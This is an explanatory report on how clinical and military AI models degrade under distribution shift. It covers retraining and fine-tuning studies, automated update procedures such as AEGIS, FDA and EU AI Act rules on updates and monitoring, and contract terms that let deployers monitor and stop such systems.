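Some researchers have tried to reduce the need for retraining by building models that resist shift from the start. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on hospital data in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*. They divided intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, into four periods between 2008 and 2019. Neural networks used data available four hours after admission to predict death within a week, a long stay, sepsis, and the need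 for a ventilator.

Performance fell most for sepsis prediction. When tested on patients from 2017–2019, a model trained on 2008–2010 data had an AUROC 0.090 lower than a model trained on 2017–2019 data. The paper defines shift as this difference between models tested on the same patients, so the drop can't be explained by later patients being harder to classify. The reported 95% interval of 0.080 to 0.101 looks too narrow, since the test set for that period included only about 114 septic patients.

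The researchers then tried two kinds of remedy. *Domain generalisation* looks for patterns that hold in every past period, or gives the most weight in training to the period where the model does worst. *Unsupervised domain adaptation* also uses new patients whose outcomes are unknown (up to 1,500 in this study) and adjusts the network until it represents old and new patients in similar ways. Both remedies and the ordinary model they were compared with could use data from 2008 to 2016.

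Neither produced more robust models. Some models did significantly better than those from ordinary training and others significantly worse, but Guo and colleagues describe all the differences as relatively small. Training on more recent years helped more. An ordinary model trained on 2008–2016 gained up to 0.049 in AUROC over the 2008–2010 model, though on some outcomes it remained up to 0.071 behind one trained on 2017–2019.

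Guo and colleagues restated the sepsis results for a hypothetical group of 100 intensive-care patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, with an alarm set at a predicted risk of 10%.

| Training data | Tested on | Septic patients missed, of 11 | False alarms among the other 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, with domain adaptation | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
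| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

A decade of shift led to one more missed patient and seven more false alarms per 100 admissions. The model trained on 2017–2019 data missed more patients than the one trained on 2008–2016 data but raised fewer false alarms, so a fixed threshold of 10% gives the two models different trade-offs between missed patients and false alarms. The 2017–2019 model is also an ideal that no hospital could have had in 2017, because training it required outcomes that were not yet known.

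If sepsis is rarer among new patients than old ones, a method that forces the two groups to look alike may make some healthy new patients resemble septic old ones. Guo and colleagues cite research showing that such methods fail to help when the outcome's rate or its link to the inputs changes.

Newer results partly differ. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) trained models on American patient records from 2012 to 2021 and tested them on patients admitted later. It also tested models across hospitals. Adaptation methods generally beat an unadapted model, although one group of them gave less stable gains. The simplest methods barely helped. One of these, DANN, works on the same adversarial principle as a method Guo and colleagues had tested, with similar results. The paper's new method performed best, but independent researchers should test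 it before a hospital relies on it.

*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) also claims an advantage for its own method, based on simulations and a test on suicide-risk prediction at Mass General Brigham and Duke. Another approach starts from a foundation model trained on a very large set of health records, and *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* cites research in which such models held up better over time. These results weaken any claim that robust training cannot work, but they do not yet give a hospital good reason to skip retraining, because the older finding came from a comparison by researchers who had no method of their own to promote.

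### Seven Toronto hospitals: fine-tuning and triggered updates

*Fine-tuning* uses a site's own cases to adjust a model trained elsewhere, so it needs fewer local records than training a new model. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested fine-tuning on a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. They used records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals, five academic and two community.

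Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by an average of 0.04 in both groups. Training only on community hospitals raised it by 0.05 at those hospitals, but that difference is well within the variation between sites. Fine-tuning a model from the same type of hospital helped at six of the seven. At the seventh, the best model was trained without data from one particular hospital, so adding data from another site can make a model worse.

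In the same study, a model got steadily worse at academic hospitals as the researchers fine-tuned it on more data from community hospitals. Engineers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Fine-tuning changes the weights that stored the earlier patterns, and the new data provides no training signal to preserve them. Forgetting matters little to a community hospital that never treats the kinds of patients academic hospitals treat, but much more to a vendor that sends one updated model to all its customers.

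Subasri and colleagues then simulated automatic updates to a model trained on data up to 2018, covering March 2019 to August 2020. Each day, software used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test to compare the model's outputs from the past 14 days with earlier ones. If it found a shift, it updated the model on data from recent patients. The best settings used 60 days of data, a significance level of 1% and 1,000 patient encounters for each test. Longer training caused forgetting and overfitting.

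Updates triggered by a shift worked better than updates at fixed intervals, and better than leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic. The size of the benefit is unclear. The paper reports an AUROC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model, which seems likely to be a misprint. Even if the updated model had scored a perfect 1.0, the unchanged one would have scored only 0.56, but it scored 0.75 or more in the diagnostic groups reported in the same paper. The researchers also appear to have chosen the settings using the same 18 months of data on which they tested the updates, which would inflate the measured benefit.

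The detector found no shift when two of the hospitals switched to high-sensitivity troponin tests, the example of concept shift given earlier. The model may have hardly used troponin, or the detector may have missed the change.

### The risks of continual updating

*Continual updating* repeats these adjustments indefinitely as new cases arrive. It can keep up with a fast-moving change such as a pandemic, but small losses of older abilities can build up, and test results for last month's version no longer apply to the one in use.

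The model can also learn from outcomes it has changed. In the earlier example of septic shock, 47% of flagged patients would have gone into shock without treatment, but only 24% did after staff responded to the alarm. A model retrained on those records will learn that such patients have a 24% risk. If the alert threshold is 30%, the model will stop flagging them, staff will stop treating them early, and more of them will go into shock until another update raises their predicted risk. Subasri and colleagues name such feedback loops as a risk, but their simulation could not test for them because it used past records.

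The most automated option, included in Guan and colleagues' review of remedies, is *test-time adaptation*, which adjusts a model to incoming cases while it runs, usually without data on their outcomes. Automatic adaptation to unlabelled data can be manipulated, because anyone who supplies some of the inputs can influence how the model changes.

| Method | Labelled data needed | When it fits | Main risk |
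|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | About 100 cases for a rough intercept; more for the slope | The ranking is sound but the risks are too high or too low | Errors in separate groups that cancel out on average |
| Retraining on recent data | Enough cases to learn every important pattern again | The relation between inputs and outcome has changed | Losing rare cases that appear only in older records |
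| Fine-tuning per site | Fewer local cases, plus a good model from similar sites | A site differs from the training data in a stable way | Forgetting other sites; overfitting at a small one |
| Continual updating | A steady supply of prompt, reliable outcomes | Conditions keep changing quickly | Accumulated forgetting, feedback loops, no fixed version to test |

A hospital should normally try the methods in the order the table lists them and stop at the first that works. Each method changes more of the model than the one before, so it needs more data and takes more work to check.

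### Returning the model to service

The deployer should test an updated model as a new version and obtain any legal approval the change needs. A short silent trial on current cases shows whether the update solved the problem. The deployer also needs a fixed set of older cases to check whether the update made performance worse on them, and a working copy of the previous version in case it has to switch back.

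Overall scores can hide changes for individual patients. When Bilionis and colleagues retrained their diabetes model, up to 7% of predictions flipped between consecutive versions. A child could move from high risk to low although nothing about the child had changed. Predictions were less stable for older children than for younger ones, even when average accuracy showed no problem. A hospital can run both versions on the same 2,000 patients and list everyone for whom only one version raises an alarm. If that is 3% of patients, a doctor has 60 charts to read, which takes about 20 hours. The doctor can then judge whether the new version is usually right when the two differ.

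Forgetting is especially dangerous when an opponent can exploit it. The invented detector found 95% of launchers in the open but only 40% under netting. Suppose the developer fine-tunes it only on images of netting, and it now finds 80% of launchers under nets but only 60% of those in the open. On recent images, in which every launcher is under a net, its detection rate appears to have doubled. The opponent can lower that rate to 60% by removing the nets. The release test therefore has to include launchers in the open and under every kind of concealment the detector is meant to handle, even kinds the opponent has stopped using.

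## Who must monitor and who may change the system

An AI system needs people to review its monitoring results and people with the authority to repair it. The developer, the organisation that deploys the system, the person who uses its output, and the regulator share this work. A duty can go undone because each reasonably believes it belongs to another.

Rotalinti and colleagues describe a breast screening case in which a routine software update to a mammography machine changed the look of its images. The recall rate of the AI system reading them tripled, although nobody had changed the AI. In such a case, the AI's developer has no new version to test, and a regulator that reviews changes to the AI has nothing to review. The hospital's engineers know about the update but may not know that it affects the AI.

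| Duty | Who is best placed to do it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| State the operating conditions | Developer | The deployer moves the system to a new ward or region without asking |
| Test on local cases | Deploying organisation | Managers assume that the regulator's approval covers their patients |
| Report changes to scanners, laboratory tests or sensors | The deployer's technical staff | They have no list of the models that use the data |
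| Question a single output | Nurse, doctor or analyst | The user assumes that the software has checked the record |
| Measure performance against outcomes | Deploying organisation | It has the outcomes, but the vendor keeps the scores |
| Look for faults common to many sites | Developer and regulator | Each site sees a few cases and tells nobody |
| Decide whether to install a new version | Deploying organisation, after any legal approval | The update installs itself |
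| Stop the system | One named person at the deploying organisation | That person must first ask a committee or the vendor |

### Updating a medical device in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical AI as a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, most AI-enabled devices fall into the moderate-risk class and reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker compares its device with one already on sale. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission.

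A *predetermined change control plan* lets a maker get approval for such changes in advance. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If a change is in the plan and meets its performance targets by the agreed methods, the maker documents the change and releases it without another submission. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply.

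The changes must keep the device within its intended use. FDA's examples include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients and accepting images from other makes of scanner. In its worked example, a system highlights possible cancers in images taken with a special drug. The maker can release a retrained version that works 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, because the plan allowed for it, but a version for a different dose needs a new submission. Similarly, a plan for the invented sepsis alarm could cover yearly recalibration for adults on general wards, but not an extension to children.

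A plan may allow a change at all sites or only at some, so it could cover fine-tuning for each hospital. FDA also recommends that makers summarise the device's current performance and tell users what has changed, for example through a version history.

These plans are optional. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 16.7% of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 reported one. Lee, Choi and colleagues point out in *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* that the plans offer less structure for unplanned changes caused by drift. For example, a maker can plan to recalibrate every year but can't specify in advance how to respond to a disease that doesn't yet exist.

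### What American monitoring misses

Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. A fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% may never produce a report, because a doctor treating one missed patient cannot tell whether last year's model would have caught the case. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports on devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found that much of the information was missing or inaccurate. It also found that the reports left out the most significant risks, such as unrepresentative training data.

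Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a post-deployment surveillance plan for only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools. If the review relied on public documents, it may have missed unpublished plans. But a hospital can't rely on a plan it hasn't seen, so it should ask the vendor for a copy before buying.

FDA has begun to collect better evidence. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that tests medical devices, announced an FDA contract to track how AI-enabled devices perform in American hospitals. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data, test selected devices in its laboratory, and publish its evaluations and a monitoring tool that any hospital can use. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027. If the 12 months start after that, a full year of results will not exist before spring 2028. ECRI doesn't say in the announcement how many hospitals or devices the project will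 include, or how it will establish patients' true outcomes. Hospitals that volunteer may also monitor their systems better than most.

Some hospital software is not regulated as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes administrative software, such as billing and scheduling programs. It also excludes some software that advises clinicians, provided that it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and that clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation without relying primarily on the software. FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support treated software that raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as a device, but whether a particular product is a device depends on its design and intended use.

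A hospital should ask the vendor to state in writing whether FDA regulates the product. If FDA doesn't, no regulator reviews the vendor's updates as device changes, and ECRI's project on medical devices is unlikely to cover the product. The hospital's own tests may then be the only independent check.

### Duties in the European Union

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the Medical Devices Regulation remains the main European law for medical AI. It requires makers to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, and a maker must satisfy both laws.

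The AI Act divides monitoring between the *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

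Article 26 also addresses distribution shift fairly directly by requiring a deployer that controls the input data to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. A hospital that sends children's records to a model meant for adults would not meet this requirement. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so a hospital should get legal advice before it retrains a vendor's model.

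Makers have less certainty about updates in the European Union than in the United States. Article 43(4) of the AI Act exempts certain changes from a new assessment if the provider specified them at the start. But Afdideh and colleagues note that the meaning of "substantial modification" remains unclear and that Europe has no equivalent of the American change control plan. A maker might therefore be able to release an update in the United States but need a new assessment before releasing it in the European Union.

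A 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The monitoring duties in medical device law apply in the meantime.

Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If an army's image detector also helps a civilian agency search for flood survivors, the exclusion does not cover that use.

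### AEGIS as a worked decision procedure

None of these laws specifies how far sensitivity may fall before a hospital must act. AEGIS, which Afdideh and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026, uses fixed rules to turn test results into decisions. Each time new data arrive, it retrains the model and makes one of four decisions on whether the new version may be released. It has a separate alarm for the model already in use.

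The main demonstration of AEGIS uses intensive-care records to identify patients with sepsis. AEGIS tests every candidate model on the same 4,067 patients, whose records are kept out of the training data, and tests the released model on the newest batch of data. It checks the rules for candidates in order and applies the first that fits.

| Order | Condition in the sepsis demonstration | Result |
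|---|---|---|
| 1 | Candidate's sensitivity is below 0.65 | Reject |
| 2 | Sensitivity is below 0.66, specificity is below 0.60, or sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved model (0.723) | Clinical review |
| 3 | Between 30% and 70% of 34 monitored inputs have shifted, or there is a concern about fairness or explainability | Conditional approval, with closer monitoring |
| 4 | None of the above | Approve |
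| Separate | On the newest batch, the released model's sensitivity is below 0.65 or has dropped by 0.02 to 0.03 from its benchmark score, or more than 90% of inputs have shifted | Alarm |

The floor of 0.65 is the average sensitivity of ordinary early-warning scores in published reviews, so the rule rejects a model that is less sensitive than the average simpler tool. Afdideh and colleagues then ran 11 rounds, damaging some of the data to trigger each result.

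| Round | New data | Candidate's sensitivity | Inputs shifted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Ordinary patients from one hospital | 0.723–0.753 | 0% | Approve |
| 6 | Half the patients from a second hospital | 0.809 | 41% | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Ordinary patients | 0.702 | 0% | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with extreme distortion of every monitored input | 0.697 | 100% | Approve, with alarm |
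| 9 | Ordinary patients | 0.824 | 3% | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 patients with corrupted inputs and labels | 0.428 | 100% | Reject, with alarm |

The separate alarm is the most useful idea here because a procedure that evaluated only candidates would have rejected the new model in round 10 and left the current one in use. The current model was also failing, so a hospital would have had no safe version to run. Even with the alarm, the hospital would need a named person to receive it and return staff to the ordinary checklist.

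The rules also have faults that a hospital should correct before copying them. The candidate in round 8 was 0.026 below the reference, so rule 2 should have sent it to clinical review. AEGIS approved it, apparently because the procedure sets that comparison aside when the alarm sounds. The alarm therefore made release easier when the data looked most unusual. The limits for shifted inputs also leave a gap. If 50% of inputs have shifted, a candidate gets only conditional approval, but if 80% have shifted, it can get full approval with no alarm.

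In the sepsis demonstration, each new batch joins the training data regardless of the decision. After round 10, corrupted records made up about half of the training set, and the next candidate would also have been trained on them. The general description of AEGIS calls for expert review before new data enter the training set, and a hospital should insist on that step.

Some of the limits are too fine for the amount of data available. If 8.8% of the benchmark patients had sepsis, as in the first training set, that is about 357 people, and the drop that triggered the review in round 7 amounts to seven or eight patients. When the researchers resampled the data, only 59% of the resamples led to the same decision. For samples smaller than about 500, they recommend confidence intervals instead of fixed cut-offs.

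The rounds with damaged data show that the rules run as written, but not that they would catch a real failure. A more realistic test compared batches of real patients from two hospitals. AEGIS flagged every batch of 500 patients from the second hospital as at least a minor shift, and none from the first. It flagged no batches of 100 from either hospital, even though the underlying shift scores separated the two perfectly. Even batches of 1,000 never came near the 90% limit for an alarm, so a complete change of hospital would not have set off that trigger.

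Afdideh and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept with illustrative thresholds. The sepsis model used data from each patient's entire stay, so it could not have given an early warning. The shift score does not detect concept shift, although a drop in the released model's measured sensitivity might reveal it.

A second demonstration, on brain-tumour scans, used only approval, rejection and the alarm. Each candidate had to beat the last approved model. After one model scored 0.742, AEGIS rejected the next five, which scored 0.698 to 0.723. With a margin of 0.019, AEGIS would have approved all five, because each approval would have lowered the standard for the next. Requiring every candidate to beat the last approved model can block good updates after one lucky score. Allowing a margin makes this less likely but can let performance decline gradually. Comparing each candidate with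 a fixed minimum as well as the latest model limits that decline.

### Military rules and the people who apply them

The January 2023 Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It makes the Pentagon's test office responsible for checking that tests are realistic. It also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must approve every strike. After a software change, testers must check that safety features still work, and any new way of operating, including one that results from machine learning, needs further testing. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

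The directive covers weapon systems, so software such as Maven, which proposes targets for people to approve, seems to fall largely outside its special review, much as some advisory software falls outside American medical device law. Both exemptions make sense only if the person reviewing the output can really check it. That requires time and a source of information other than the record the software used, which the reviewers of the Minab target did not have.

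In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo making Maven a *program of record*, a status that normally brings stable funding, and pushing every service branch to adopt it by September, according to Military Times, citing Reuters. That funding could pay for better testing and record-keeping. But in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% and Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one, according to Politico reporting that Military Times cites.

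These cuts affect monitoring because such staff help to establish what a strike hit. If one person spent 30 minutes on each of the 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the Iran war, that would take 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Central Command, said in March that a commander, not a machine or a software engineer, will ultimately be held responsible. Commanders can exercise that responsibility only if someone gives them the error rates.

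Britain uses similarly flexible language about weapons. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936 (2024), covers AI across defence, including software that only advises. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the organisation, so on paper somebody must now answer for a targeting aid as well as for a missile. Public evidence does not show whether British systems perform better as a result.

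### Barriers common to hospitals and armed forces

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4) in March 2026, after workshops with practitioners and a literature review. According to ExecutiveGov, the report covers six things to monitor: whether the system does its task, whether its infrastructure works, how people use it, security, compliance with rules, and effects on society. Distribution shift belongs mainly to the first, but the obstacles to monitoring it often fall under the other five.

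Scattered logs are one obstacle to monitoring. A hospital may keep laboratory results in one system and alarms in another, while the vendor holds the model's scores. An armed force may store drone images, target lists and strike reports separately. Without a common case number and accurate times, nobody can match a prediction with its outcome. NIST also found too few specialists, no widely accepted standards for monitoring tools, and little research on how people and AI influence each other over time.

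Organisations also have few ways to share information about incidents. Vendor contracts and patient privacy can limit what hospitals share, and secrecy limits what armed forces share. Both could still share a short notice giving the system version, the changed input and the observed effect. A notice that a certain scanner update tripled recalls contains no patient data and would let other hospitals check their own machines the same day.

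### Faster updates or slower approval

The argument for faster updates is that waiting also harms patients. In the earlier invented example, the degraded alarm caught sepsis early in 18 fewer patients per 1,000. At 40 patients a day, a three-month wait for approval of a repair would mean about 65 fewer early detections. In national security, an opponent can change its camouflage in less than three months.

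Hospitals and device makers have also objected to heavier rules. The American Hospital Association wants makers to have the option of a simpler clearance process if they submit detailed monitoring plans, 24x7 reports. The trade group AdvaMed warned FDA that duplicate monitoring requirements could undermine safety and innovation, according to MedTech Dive. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that "locked" models, which do not change by themselves, may not need monitoring after sale. The hospital evidence contradicts that argument, because all four systems in Kopanitsa's study lost calibration even though nobody changed them.

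One argument for slower approval is that many devices had little evidence behind them when they were cleared. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined AI devices cleared up to July 2023 and found that most had no study design or timing reported in their clearance summary or in a peer-reviewed publication. Makers had recalled 5.8% of the devices, a lower rate than for other devices cleared by the same route. This is only mildly reassuring, because the reporting system misses gradual declines in performance. Frequent updates also leave less time to collect outcome data on any one version.

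How quickly a system should be changed depends on the type of change. Hiding a failing model's output should need no outside approval, and returning to a previously tested version should be quick if it still suits current data. Recalibration within agreed limits can go ahead after a short local test. A new group of patients, a new type of target or a new use needs a full review, because the old evidence is of little use in predicting how the system will perform. In an emergency, a deployer can restrict the system and add human checks while that review continues.

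### What a contract should secure

A deployer can do little to monitor or change a system if the vendor controls the data and the ability to shut the system down. Some contract terms are a small concession for the vendor before signing but are hard to obtain once a system is failing.

| Subject | What the contract should provide |
|---|---|
| Data access | Every score, with its time, model version and inputs, in a form the deployer can export; a summary of the training data; permission to share results with independent testers |
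| Version changes | 60 days' written notice, with a list of changes and test results; no automatic installation; the old version stays available until the new one passes a local test |
| Urgent security repairs | Shorter notice, with proof that the model's outputs on a fixed set of cases have not changed |
| Monitoring | Who measures what, how often, and who pays for reviewing outcomes; a minimum performance on the deployer's own cases |
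| Faults elsewhere | The vendor tells all customers within days when any site finds a serious fault |
| Right to stop | The deployer may hide or switch off the output at once, without the vendor's consent or a penalty, and may keep the model running silently for investigation |
| Local retraining | Who may use local data, who owns the adjusted model, and who takes on the legal duties |

The right to publish test results is especially important because other buyers depend on those results. The studies of Epic's sepsis model were possible only because hospitals could compare the model's scores with their own patients' outcomes.

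An armed force needs further protection because a vendor that changes or withdraws software during an operation could leave a unit without a tool it relies on. The contract should keep the tested version running for the whole deployment unless the commander agrees to replace it. It should also give the government the logs and labelled images it needs to retest the system or have another company repair it. The commander should be able to switch the system off from the field, even when the unit has no connection to the vendor.
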